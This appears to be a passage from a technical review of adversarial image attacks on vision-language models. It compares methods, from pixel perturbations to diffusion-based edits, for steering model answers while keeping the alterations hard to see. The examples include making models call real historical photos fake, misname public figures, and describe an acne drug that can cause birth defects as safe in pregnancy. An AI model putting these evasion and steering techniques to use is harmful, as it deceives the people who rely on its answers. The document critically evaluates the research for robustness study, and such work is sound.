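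AnyAttack's near-zero rates are probably weak evidence about the new models. Its rate on LLaVA-1.6, an open model that has not changed, was 38.4% in the 2025 tests but 2.3% in the 2026 tests. M-Attack's rate on the same model barely changed, from 67.1% to 68.0%. AnyAttack's drop therefore seems to come from how the researchers ran the attack.

IAU-FOA makes two main changes. It no longer requires a match for every group of patches, since a bad match can pull the perturbation towards a chance similarity in one surrogate. It also simulates changes in exposure and light colour on the altered image during optimisation, so the perturbation must also work under them. In a test on 100 image pairs, the average success rate over six commercial models was 85.5%. It fell to 67.5% without the lighting changes and to 69.2% without any patch matching.

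In August 2026, the same researchers tested IAU-FOA on five newer models. Its success rate ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and was 75.6% on Claude Opus 5.

These perturbations also survive some ordinary processing. JPEG compression at a quality typical of web images lowered the average from 85.5% to 80.3%. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%.

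### Confident answers about the wrong picture

Caption scores are a poor measure of how a changed answer could affect the person reading it. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (ICML 2026), Zhang and colleagues chose tasks in which people might act on the answer. They made the images with standard PGD on several public CLIP encoders and tested them on six commercial or openly available models. They usually limited pixel changes to 8/255, half of M-Attack's limit.

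In one test, they took eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, and moved each towards the phrase "fake news" in the shared space of images and text. They asked every model five times per picture whether the event was real. In another test, they steered photographs of ten public figures towards one another, giving 90 pairs, and asked the models who was in each picture.

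| Model | Called the event fake | Named the chosen person | Did not name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Declines to identify people | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declines to identify people | – |

(The two tests used different versions of Gemini.)

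The results on people come closest to a strict test, because a model that gives the chosen name has normally stopped giving the real one. They again show that hiding a person's identity is much easier than getting the model to name a chosen person instead. Steering worked better between people of the same gender, but ten people are too few to separate the effect of gender from that of pose or camera angle.

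The "fake" verdicts are harder to interpret because the pictures really had been altered, and a model might call a photograph fake because it detected the noise. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues showed several models an original portrait beside its altered version. The models identified them as two different people, but when asked which picture had been manipulated, they all chose correctly and pointed to the noise. Repeating the news test with perturbations aimed at an unrelated phrase would show how much of the effect comes from "fake news" itself.

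Smaller pixel changes were enough to alter product advice. All the models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung watch, but most chose the Samsung after changes of at most 4/255 moved the Apple Watch image towards a toy watch made of candy. Under the same limit, almost no attempt to make the models name a chosen person succeeded. This is probably because a choice between two products can flip as soon as one looks somewhat worse, whereas getting a model to name a particular person requires a much more specific change.

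The researchers also altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models then described it as safe to take during pregnancy in every trial, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug. This attack needed a much larger budget, 32/255, because models read the name on the box well. At that budget, PSNR can fall as low as 18 dB.

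Text in the picture protects the reader in other ways too. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the steering failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some of them, but when asked what the article said, the model still read the printed text and gave the correct name. Long answers can also reveal the deception. Grok called altered packaging of Tylenol, a common painkiller, unsafe in pregnancy, but its explanation named Roaccutane, the researchers' target drug. A web search is a less reliable check because some altered portraits also misled Google's reverse image search.

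### Sixteen levels are not imperceptible

Many of these papers call their perturbations imperceptible. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment* requires an altered image that is "visually indistinguishable" from the source, but only the budget in its objective limits visible change. In Li and colleagues' results, the columns labelled "imperceptibility" contain two averages of the pixel changes. M-Attack's figure at 16/255 corresponds to a PSNR of about 29 dB. The budget, the pixel averages and PSNR do not measure what people see.

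The viewing tests described earlier contradict the general claim, because people noticed that many of the images from M-Attack's successor had been altered. More than half still passed as clean, even at 16/255, so a good method's changes can often go unnoticed when viewers can't compare the image with the original. But this depends on the method as much as the budget, since AnyAttack leaves conspicuous patterns at the same ε.

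Picture size may also matter. The tests of M-Attack, FOA-Attack and IAU-FOA used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, much smaller than an ordinary photograph. Zhang and colleagues used more realistic material and report that their perturbations are not fully imperceptible. Even at 4/255 and 8/255, recognisable features tend to appear and can be apparent in high-resolution pictures. Their examples at 8/255 range from barely noticeable to fairly obvious.

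That weakens their results somewhat, because their definition of success also requires an exchange that looks normal to the reader, but their success rates measure only the model's answers. They reply that a false claim can spread even if some readers notice the noise. This is true of misinformation but less reassuring for a tester who needs pictures that look unchanged to everyone.

They suspect that strong transfer inherently needs larger patterns, which would fit the idea that models share visible features. They also suggest making the patterns less visible by adding a measure of perceived difference to the loss, or by choosing sources and targets that already look alike, such as people in similar poses. They tried neither, so their pictures don't show how faint a transferred perturbation can be.

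## Confining the change to one region or one band of detail

Transferred perturbations usually cover the whole picture, including plain areas where the target's pattern is easy to see. *VEAttack* shows an example in which AnyAttack and FOA-Attack left recognisable outlines of fruit on a plain green leaf. When the amount of change is limited, altering only the object at issue, or only the kind of detail that people see poorly, could avoid this.

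Altering only a small object can save a lot. If every value in a share p of the picture moves by k levels and the rest stays as it was, the mean squared error is p × k². PSNR is then higher than for the same change across the whole picture by:

10 · log₁₀(1/p) decibels

Confining the change to an object that fills a tenth of the picture raises the PSNR of the whole image by 10 dB, so a change of 16 levels gives 34 dB instead of 24. For an object that fills 62% of the picture, the gain is only 2 dB.

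### Why noise shows on sky and hides in grass

People find a change harder to see on a busy surface than on a smooth one. This effect is visual masking. *GreedyFool* (2020), a paper on fooling image classifiers, demonstrates it by changing small windows of 3 by 3 pixels by 100 levels. The windows stand out in a smooth part of the photograph but are hard to make out in a textured part. As a measure of how busy the surroundings are, the paper uses the standard deviation of nine values, those of a pixel and its eight neighbours:

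SD = √(Σ (pᵢ − μ)² / 9)

Here μ is the average of the nine values. If the values in a patch of sky are all 200 or 201, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and a change of 4 levels is at least eight times that. In grass with a standard deviation of 20, the same change is only a fifth of that.

An ordinary budget allows the same change in flat areas as in textured ones. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found that noise was easier to see in flat areas when they made VIP's perturbations, which hide part of a photograph from a model. Surprisingly, their images looked closer to the originals without any cap than with a cap of 51 levels (SSIM of 0.89 against 0.80 on BLIP-2, and 0.86 against 0.64 on InstructBLIP). Every image allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the difference must come from which solution the optimiser finds. The researchers suspect that the best cap varies by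 region, and that a single high cap leads the optimiser to poor solutions with visible noise in flat areas. They leave a budget that varies with texture to future work.

### Swapping one object

*Replace-then-Perturb* (2024) confines the change through its choice of target image. A segmentation model finds a named object, such as a stop sign, and an inpainting model replaces it with a 50 mph sign. The edited photograph can then serve as the target. Since it differs from the source only at the sign, the optimiser doesn't need to change how the model interprets the rest of the street.

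Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, a CVPR 2026 paper, need only two words, such as "dog" and "cat". Their method depends on a detail of attention, the step in which a vision encoder mixes information between patches. Each patch j has a value vector Vⱼ, the content it can pass on, and a weight Aᵢⱼ sets how much of that content patch i receives:

mixed vector of patch i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · Vⱼ

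After a step that mixes information between patches, the vector for a patch of dog also contains information about the lawn. Most steering methods work on vectors from after the last mixing step. V-Attack works on the value vectors that go into that step. Earlier layers have already mixed information between patches to some extent, so these vectors are not obviously more local.

Nie and colleagues compared the ordinary patch vectors in a CLIP encoder with its value vectors. A few strong entries dominated the patch vectors, and the same entries stood out in the encoder's summary of the whole image. The entries in the value vectors were more even. The best match with the word "dog" scored 0.28 among the value vectors and 0.22 among the patch vectors. The matching value vectors were located on the animal, while the matching patch vectors were scattered.

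V-Attack repeats three steps, 200 times in the main tests:

1. It takes a random crop of the altered picture and extracts the value vectors from each surrogate's last attention layer. It then lets these vectors attend to one another once more, which helps mainly with detailed questions.
2. It compares every value vector with the word "dog" and keeps those that score above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarity.
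3. It adjusts the pixels to make the selected vectors more similar to "cat" and less similar to "dog".

Without vector selection, V-Attack's score on questions put to DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463. V-Attack targets one object, but its loss has no term that protects the lawn, and its algorithm lets every pixel change within the budget. The PSNR gain calculated above therefore does not automatically apply.

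In the main test, GPT-4o picked the main object in each of 300 COCO photographs and a replacement from the same broad category, such as a raccoon for a bulldog. The tested models described each picture in one sentence and answered three questions that referred to the object without naming it. According to the supplement to *V-Attack*, an answer scores 1 if it mentions the target and not the source, 0 if it mentions the source and not the target, and 0.5 otherwise. At 16/255, V-Attack averaged 0.567 on descriptions and 0.560 on questions over four models, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for M-Attack. V-Attack's description score was 0.534 against GPT-5 and 0.263 against Claude 4.

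These averages are not success rates, although the paper calls them that, because any answer that names neither object earns half a point. A change that only disrupts recognition can therefore still score well. An average of 0.567 could mean that 56.7% of the answers were complete swaps, or as few as 13.4%, and Claude 4's 0.263 is compatible with no complete swaps. The score also covers only the two objects. The rest of the scene survives in the examples that Nie and colleagues show (GPT-4o describes an apple beside a black office telephone on a desk), but unlike the *ADVEDM* study, they don't measure how often this happens.

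A comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photographs says more about the cost in pixels. The baseline uses the same surrogates and the same random crops but acts on all patch vectors:

| Model | All patches, 8/255 | V-Attack, 8/255 | All patches, 16/255 | V-Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.289 | 0.352 | 0.388 | 0.471 |
| InternVL | 0.261 | 0.315 | 0.325 | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.249 | 0.292 | 0.349 | 0.421 |

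With half the budget, V-Attack scored 84% to 97% as high as the baseline did at 16/255. This is decent evidence that a narrower goal needs less change. However, the two methods differ in both the patches they act on and the type of vector they use, and V-Attack did worse on every model tested when it used ordinary patch vectors.

There is less evidence on appearance. V-Attack's average pixel change was about 6% smaller than M-Attack's, but the paper reports no SSIM and no test with viewers. The supplement notes a practical drawback of visible noise. GPT-4o sometimes gave the wrong answer but added that the picture might be AI-generated.

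### Hiding one object

VIP hides an object by working on the two quantities in the attention formula. It lowers the weights Aᵢⱼ for every patch j in the private region, so that other patches take little from it, and it shortens the value vectors Vⱼ, so that there is little to take:

L = sum over layers and attention heads of [Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ + λ · Σⱼ ‖Vⱼ‖], with j running over the private region

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs without a pixel budget. They asked each model whether the hidden object was in the image, and compared its descriptions before and after on a scale where 1 means the same meaning:

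| Model | Object still detected | SSIM | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.7% | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| InstructBLIP | 10.5% | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| BLIP-2 | 6.1% | 0.89 | 0.30 |

The objects disappear reliably, but the descriptions change a lot. Some change is unavoidable, because the hidden regions covered 62% to 63% of the picture on average, and even an accurate description of the rest would differ from the original description. The similarity score therefore doesn't measure how well the descriptions preserve the rest of the picture.

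The method's results also depend on how many encoder layers the loss includes. With 24 layers, BLIP-2 detected 6.1% of the objects, but with 32 it detected 65.4%. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues think that in the deepest layers a token no longer represents its own patch. This seems to conflict with V-Attack's use of the last layer, though the encoders differ, and Nie and colleagues checked directly that their value vectors still corresponded to objects.

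Guesmi and Shafique count the objects in the descriptions instead. Their method, background-consistent re-encoding (BCR), fills the gap that suppression leaves. One loss term gives the region's vectors the same average and spread as those of the background. Another pulls each of them towards a weighted average of background vectors. A third keeps the background's own vectors where they were, and a fourth penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. With a budget of 51/255 for both methods, the ranges over the same three models were:

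| Measure | VIP | BCR |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: object gone from the description | 93–98% | 92–98% |
| ImageNet: original objects still named | 57–62% | 81–86% |
| COCO: object gone from the description | 80–88% | 89–95% |
| COCO: original objects still named | 42–48% | 77–82% |
| SSIM | 0.65–0.80 | 0.94–0.96 |

The image-quality comparison is somewhat unfair to VIP, because in VIP's own tests this budget produced worse images than no budget. Even without a budget, though, VIP's scores of 0.77 to 0.89 are below BCR's.

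The evidence that BCR makes models invent fewer objects is weaker than it seems, because the figures for invented objects add little to the figures for original objects still named. In 23 of the 24 main results for altered images, the two percentages add up to exactly 100%. Their definitions don't require this, because they have different denominators and an object that is new to the description may really be in the picture.

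When VIP hid a person in a park, InstructBLIP described a fire hydrant that wasn't there, whereas with BCR it still mentioned the pigeons and the bench. But in an underwater scene, BCR led the model to report a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. This protects the owner's privacy, but the description is still false, and because a sea urchin fits the reef, a reader has less reason to doubt it than the fire hydrant. Both methods need white-box access.

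### Changing one band of detail

An image can also be split by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness rises and falls across it. Low frequencies carry gradual changes such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies carry hair, grain and sharp edges. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves with different frequencies, so a method can alter some of the waves and convert the result back to pixels.

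Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, rejected low frequencies because changes there were visible. They used a narrow middle band, from 49% to 51% of the maximum frequency, to change captions, and the top 15% to change whether a model judged a picture to be real or generated. Without access to gradients, they tried 10 random changes in each round for captions, or 20 for realism, and kept the one that changed the model's answer most. They stopped after at most five rounds.

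The effect on captions was modest. The researchers aimed to bring the similarity between old and new captions below 0.5, but Qwen2-VL-7B's captions of real photographs kept an average similarity of 0.74 to 0.89. A cross-check in the same study suggests that much of this shift was incidental. High-frequency changes chosen to affect realism, without regard to captions, shifted the captions of real images by 0.133, compared with 0.168 for changes chosen to alter captions.

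The effect on judgements of realism varied by model. Qwen2-VL-7B classified 91.6% of COCO photographs as real before the change and 91.0% after. For the larger of two BLIP-2 models, the share dropped from 78% to 23% on photographs from Flickr. None of this is steering towards a chosen description, since the caption test rewards any departure from the original.

Vice and colleagues call the changes imperceptible based on examples enlarged to 600%, and report no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. Each wave extends across the whole picture, so noise confined to a band of frequencies reaches smooth sky as well as textured grass and cannot take full advantage of masking. JPEG compression and resizing also tend to remove high frequencies first.

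### One texture for every picture

In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) restricted a universal perturbation, a single pattern of noise meant to work on any picture, to small local textures. They did this because many image classifiers rely on local texture, and the restricted pattern fooled more classifiers on more images.

*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, AAAI 2026) adapts this approach to VLMs. The method repeats a 64-by-64-pixel texture patch and uses a wavelet transform, which separates detail by both scale and position, to keep the pattern at the chosen scale. It also alters the vectors that the model computes from the question. The target answer was "I am sorry" for every image.

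Unaltered inputs scored 0.34 to 0.47 for semantic similarity to this target, and the full method scored 0.85 to 0.90. Part of the gain comes from altering the question's vectors as well as the image. In one test on LLaVA, the score was 0.872 with both changes, 0.693 with the image change alone and 0.424 with neither. The relevant figure here is 0.693, because someone who supplies only a picture can't alter the question's vectors.

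The paper gives little reason to think that the texture constraint itself helps. An older universal perturbation without it scored higher than Huang and colleagues' constrained one. For LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and task, the constrained version scores exactly 0.030 below the unconstrained one and the full method exactly 0.050 above it. Such constant gaps are hard to explain if each score was measured separately. Fang and colleagues give the budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another, and report no image-quality scores. A fixed pattern also cannot adapt to the picture to take advantage of masking, and its repeated tiles would probably stand out on any smooth wall.

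### Small objects, whole scenes and smooth surfaces

Confining the change helps most with a small object that has a busy surface, such as a bird among leaves. Little of the picture has to change, the texture hides the noise, and the rest of the description can stay accurate. Making a model describe a dog on a lawn as a cat on a sofa requires changing nearly every visual token, so there is no region to leave alone. V-Attack's test set reflects this by excluding scenes with no clear main object.

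Even when the change is confined to a single object, a smooth surface such as a white plate, however small, has no texture to hide the noise. Harder changes also tend to spread beyond their region. To change the identity of the mushroom, de Senneville and colleagues let their method alter every pixel, including those in the blurred background.

The encoder mixes information from different parts of the image, which might offer a way around this. Pixels in the grass affect the vectors of a plate lying on it, so an optimiser could put some of the noise in the grass and still change how the model interprets the plate. V-Attack and VIP already allow this, but neither paper measures how the noise is divided between the object and its surroundings, or how much weaker its effect is when it is placed away from the object.

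## Adding the target's features with a diffusion model

Noise is noticeable on a white plate because ordinary photographs of white plates don't contain it. Viewers would be less likely to notice added features that ordinary photographs do contain, such as a fold, a stripe or a patch of shade. Several methods try to add only such features by using a diffusion model, the type of image generator behind Stable Diffusion.

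A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. During training, a program adds random noise to a photograph in small steps until only noise remains:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

Here x is the photograph, n is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t grows. A neural network learns to predict the noise, which lets it run the process backwards. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and takes many small denoising steps:

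x_{t−1} = μ(x_t, t) + σ_t · ε_t

The first term, μ, is the network's estimate of a slightly cleaner picture, and the second adds back a little random noise. As Yao and colleagues explain, the estimate is approximately

μ(x_t, t) ≈ x_t + σ_t² · ∇ log p(x_t)

where p is how probable the picture is among natural images with the same amount of noise. The gradient points towards more probable pictures, so every denoising step is a small step uphill in naturalness. Speckle in a blue sky is improbable, and the step removes some of it.

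### Steering between the steps

Diffusion-based methods add noise to the source image and then denoise it, using the gradient of a surrogate encoder such as CLIP to nudge the image towards the target at each step. The diffusion model treats changes that look like static as noise and removes much of them, so changes that look like part of a photograph are more likely to survive. This keeps the result natural but can weaken the steering.

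*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same approach to privacy, using diffusion to stop VLMs from working out where a photograph was taken.

Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version for VLMs, AdvDiffVLM, in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*. It uses four CLIP encoders. They found that nudging alone left obvious features of the target in particular spots, so they restored small random squares of the source at every step, more often in the areas that matter most for recognising it. In a test with a single pass through the denoising steps, this lowered LPIPS from 0.269 to 0.236 but slightly weakened the steering. The full method makes ten passes to add more of the target, and its images had an LPIPS of 0.293.

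On 100 images, AdvDiffVLM made GPT-4V mention the target's main object in 37% of cases. The pixel method that Guo and colleagues chose for comparison, with a budget of 16/255, did so in 35% and had a somewhat higher LPIPS, 0.331. AdvDiffVLM was therefore modestly better at both steering the model and preserving the image's appearance, and it was about five times faster.

### Progressive Semantic Infusion

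Yao and colleagues designed Progressive Semantic Infusion (PSI) around a joint objective:

maximise alignment × naturalness = p_F(f(t) | x_adv) · p_D(x_adv)

The first factor measures how well the altered image x_adv matches the target t on the surrogate F. The second is the probability of x_adv among natural images. The reasoning is that surrogates and commercial models learned from similar photographs, so they should interpret ordinary pictures similarly and differ mainly on strange ones. If the surrogate matches an ordinary image to the target, a commercial model will probably interpret it the same way.

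Nobody can calculate p_D directly, but the logarithm of the product is a sum, so a method can improve the two factors in turn. An adjustment guided by the surrogate raises alignment, and a denoising step raises naturalness.

The product has no factor for faithfulness. An untouched photograph of the target would score very well on both counts, so something else has to hold on to the source. PSI does this in two ways, by starting from a partly noised source and by reusing noise that carries information about it:

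1. It adds noise to the source for only 20% of the full number of steps, which leaves much of the picture's layout intact. This is partial inversion.
2. For each of these steps, it calculates the exact noise term that would lead back to the source: ε̂_t = (x̂_{t−1} − μ(x̂_t, t)) / σ_t, where x̂_t is the noised source.
3. It starts denoising. At each step it chooses a region of the target image to aim at. The first region is tightly cropped around a main object, such as a cat, and later ones widen until they take in the whole target image.
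4. It draws four random regions of the current picture, picks the one that already looks most like the target region to the surrogate, and nudges it closer.
5. It takes the denoising step with the stored noise ε̂_t in place of fresh random noise, and repeats from step 3.

Without the nudges, the stored noise would reproduce the source. The surrogate's nudges pull the picture towards the target, while the stored noise keeps pulling it towards the source.

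The widening targets give the optimiser an easier task first. In a separate test, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5 81.4% of the time when the target was a crop of the main object and 73.8% when it was the full picture. The widening targets also prevent the method from overfitting to one fixed comparison, much as M-Attack's random crops do.

A simplified calculation shows why PSI nudges at every step instead of giving one large push. Suppose a nudge of size δ improves alignment by δ but reduces naturalness by δ². A single push of size S then reduces naturalness by S², while n equal nudges of size S/n give the same alignment gain and reduce naturalness by n × (S/n)² = S²/n. Real steps differ in how much they matter, so an equal split may not be the best one, but spreading the push also worked better in the experiment. Pushing only at the first step gave 57.2% success on GPT-5 with an LPIPS of 0.204,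 while spreading the push over all the steps gave 78.6% with an LPIPS of 0.192.

### Comparison with pixel methods

Yao and colleagues asked each model to describe the altered image in 30 words. They scored the answers by the same caption comparison as Li and colleagues, with the same threshold of 0.3. They also calculated a stricter rate that excludes any answer with a hint of manipulation, such as "artifact" or "overlay". The pixel methods had a budget of 16/255:

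| Method | GPT-5: success | GPT-5: success without such remarks | Claude 3.5: success | LPIPS | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.262 | 53.93 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.5% | 0.214 | 22.59 |
| AnyAttack | 24.5% | 11.2% | 7.0% | 0.478 | 68.32 |
| M-Attack | 73.8% | 54.5% | 12.4% | 0.209 | 47.68 |
| FOA-Attack | 75.8% | 56.5% | 14.6% | 0.217 | 50.37 |
| PSI | 78.6% | 62.8% | 21.8% | 0.192 | 22.14 |

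PSI leads in every column. Its success rate on GPT-5 is only 2.8 points above FOA-Attack's, and its LPIPS is about 12% lower. Its BRISQUE score, which is computed without the source image, is less than half of FOA-Attack's. PSI's images are therefore much cleaner than FOA-Attack's but only a little closer to the original photographs.

The results on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 were similar. PSI succeeded on 75.8% and 81.4% of images, compared with 73.5% and 80.0% for FOA-Attack. The gap was wider on BLIP-2 with an adversarially trained encoder, at 64.3% for PSI and 54.4% for FOA-Attack. Yao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training prepared the encoder for pixel perturbations but not for the kind of change PSI makes.

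Claude 3.5 was much harder to steer with every method. PSI succeeded on 21.8% of images, 1.5 times FOA-Attack's rate. Its success rate was 15.2% when responses that remarked on manipulation were excluded. Current Claude models may be less resistant to PSI, since later tests found them far easier to steer with pixel methods.

The column for answers without remarks is useful, but it's easy to read too much into it. A 30-word caption leaves little room to mention a strange texture, and a caption that doesn't mention one is no evidence that people can't see it. The rate of remarks also doesn't track BRISQUE closely. About 32% of AdvDiffVLM's successes on GPT-5 drew a remark, compared with 25% of FOA-Attack's and 20% of PSI's, although AdvDiffVLM's images are nearly as clean as PSI's.

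AdvDiffVLM is also a problem for the idea that natural images transfer better, because its images look natural by BRISQUE but rarely transfer. Yao and colleagues supported the idea by grouping the older methods' images by a naturalness score, which measures how confident a classifier attached to the surrogates stays under small changes to the image. Success on GPT-5 rose from 14.7% in the lowest group to 52.3% in the highest. But the groups mix images from different methods, so the trend may partly reflect which methods steer well for other reasons.

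### What the diffusion model contributes

Yao and colleagues also ran PSI on GPT-5 with one part missing at a time:

| Version | Success | Without remarks | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.6% | 62.8% | 22.14 |
| No diffusion, pixel budget 16/255 | 75.5% | 57.0% | 51.49 |
| No diffusion, pixel budget 12/255 | 65.5% | 47.4% | 42.45 |
| One fixed target instead of widening ones | 22.8% | 15.0% | 22.28 |
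| No selection of similar regions | 71.3% | 52.5% | 25.60 |
| No source information in the noise | 81.0% | 57.0% | 23.6 |

The diffusion model is responsible for most of the images' clean appearance but contributes little to the steering. Without it, success falls by only three points at 16/255, but BRISQUE more than doubles. Cutting the pixel budget from 16 to 12 levels instead lowers success by ten points and still leaves BRISQUE nearly twice that of the full method. The steering comes mainly from the changing targets. With one fixed target, the images look just as clean, but the method mostly fails.

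Yao and colleagues give no LPIPS for the versions without diffusion, so these runs don't show how much diffusion helps with faithfulness. Some of PSI's remaining distance from the source may come from encoding the picture into Stable Diffusion's compressed code and rebuilding it, which changes the picture even without steering, as it does in Latent Transfer Attack.

In the last row, PSI uses fresh random noise instead of noise that carries information about the source. Success rises from 78.6% to 81.0%, but LPIPS worsens from 0.192 to 0.241, which is worse than FOA-Attack's 0.217. BRISQUE hardly changes. GPT-5's responses also mention manipulation more often, so there are fewer successes without such a mention, even though the overall success rate is higher.

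Stronger nudges have a similar effect. As Yao and colleagues increased the strength of the nudges, success without remarks kept rising on MiniGPT-4, a small open model, but eventually fell on GPT-5 because the changes became too strong.

### Blur, compression and purification

Features that resemble part of a photograph might survive processing better than noise does. Yao and colleagues tested this by processing the images before passing them to GPT-5. Diffusion purification, the harshest of the three treatments, adds noise to the finished image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation as well.

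| Treatment | PSI: success | FOA-Attack: success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 75.8% |
| Blur | 61.1% | 58.7% |
| JPEG compression | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Diffusion purification | 34.2% | 19.7% |

The paper concludes that PSI degrades less than FOA-Attack under all three, but for blur and JPEG this is true only of the rate without remarks. Blur lowered PSI's overall success by 17.5 points and FOA-Attack's by 17.1, and JPEG lowered both by nearly the same amount.

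PSI survives purification better than pixel methods do, presumably because its changes have already survived many denoising steps. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern with AdvDiffVLM. On LLaVA, purification cut AdvDiffVLM's success rate from 91.2% to 18.0% and the strongest pixel method's from 89.5% to 4.0%. But purification still removes more than half of PSI's successes, which means that much of what steers the model is fragile detail.

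### How success rises with visible change

PSI's results give one point on the trade-off, or two counting the version without source information. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, measured several points with another diffusion method. They used a generator to create a picture of a canoe, for example, rather than starting from a photograph, and made two versions that share the first quarter of the denoising steps. After that, one version continues normally, while the other is adjusted so that an image classifier labels it as something other than a boat. A limit on the distance between the two keeps them similar, and LPIPS measures how different they end up.

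The success rate covers only pairs in which the classifier recognises the normal version. With the classifier ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and Swin-B as the model to be fooled, loosening the limit gave these results:

| LPIPS between the two versions | Success on Swin-B |
|---|---|
| 0.030 | 40.8% |
| 0.039 | 47.2% |
| 0.050 | 52.3% |
| 0.070 | 59.7% |

Hu and colleagues report that success rises roughly in a straight line with the natural logarithm of LPIPS. For these four points, the line

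success ≈ 119 + 22.3 · ln(LPIPS)

fits to within about 0.6 percentage points. Each doubling of LPIPS therefore adds about 15 points. Going from 0.035 to 0.070 buys the same gain as going from 0.070 to 0.140 would, if the line continued that far, so each further gain in success costs more visible change than the one before. The line must flatten eventually, since success can't exceed 100%.

Steering already succeeded 96.7% of the time on the surrogate at the smallest of these distances, so nearly all the extra visible change served to make it work on other models. At the loosest limits, the changes went beyond texture and blurred the top of a castle and the mast of a ship.

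A better method can improve steering and visual fidelity at the same time. The picture is still noisy between denoising steps, so a gradient calculated from it may point in a poor direction. Hu and colleagues first make a rough estimate of the finished picture, in up to four large steps, and calculate the gradient from that. In a test with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, this raised average success over six classifiers from 43.3% to 60.1% and lowered LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, from 0.055 to 0.047.

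This line of work only tested whether classifiers missed the object, which is much easier to achieve than getting a model to describe a chosen replacement, so its success rates shouldn't be applied to VLMs. In a small test, Hu and colleagues asked VLMs whether a picture showed a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus. Their method succeeded on 22.2% of images with LLaVA-1.5 and 35.1% with Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 97.5% on the surrogate. The percentages look like fractions of about 40 images, so they are rough.

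### What remains of the trade-off

Using a diffusion model improves the trade-off between success and faithfulness but doesn't remove it. PSI succeeds about as often as the best pixel methods in its comparison, while leaving far less noise and staying slightly closer to the source image. But in PSI's own ablation, higher success still comes with lower faithfulness, and some of the damage now seems to affect the scene as a whole rather than fine texture.

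The evidence for that move comes from a test in which Yao and colleagues gave models a list of things to check and asked whether an image had been manipulated. GPT-5 flagged 82% of PSI's images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 each flagged 85%. The three models flagged 96% to 100% of FOA-Attack's images and no clean ones. Their reasons for flagging PSI's images included odd relationships between objects, unclear separation of foreground and background, wrong perspective and distorted shapes. Claude 3.5 flagged none of PSI's images, but it also missed noise from other methods that people can easily see.

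A model that checks for manipulation may detect things that a person glancing at a photograph would miss. Yao and colleagues didn't test PSI with viewers. They base their claim that it leaves no perceptible pixel-level artifacts on examples and image-quality scores. Diffusion also apparently doesn't solve the problem of the white plate. In a failure case from the paper, doughnut-like patterns became visible on a smooth source image, although GPT-5 still detected the intended Christmas tree.

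The lenient threshold of 0.3 also raises the success rates of every method in the table. Yao and colleagues give no figures for PSI at a higher threshold. They say that PSI conveys the target's main content but lacks finer detail such as texture and material, so a stricter judge would probably score it lower.

They also didn't ask the models whether the source object was still there. This matters more for PSI than for most methods, because PSI puts information about the source back into the picture at every step. That keeps the photograph faithful, but it may also lead the model to still mention the dog in its answer.

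## Visible edits that still look natural

PSI keeps pulling the altered image back towards its source. Other methods relight a scene, crease a surface or replace a background. They give up faithfulness to the source and require only that the result look natural, like a photograph somebody might have taken. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defends this choice by pointing out that viewers normally have no original to compare with.

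### Large changes with few controls

A pixel perturbation adjusts more than a hundred thousand values separately, even in a small picture, but a natural-looking edit has far fewer controls. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a triangle of coloured light with nine numbers: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for the angles of its corners. Such edits are less precise than pixel perturbations but can change pixel values much more. Sunlight, for example, can brighten half a picture by 50 levels, far beyond a budget of 16/255, without looking like noise.

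With so few controls, the maker doesn't need gradients. A search can try a few hundred or a few thousand settings and use only the model's output probabilities to find the one that degrades its performance most.

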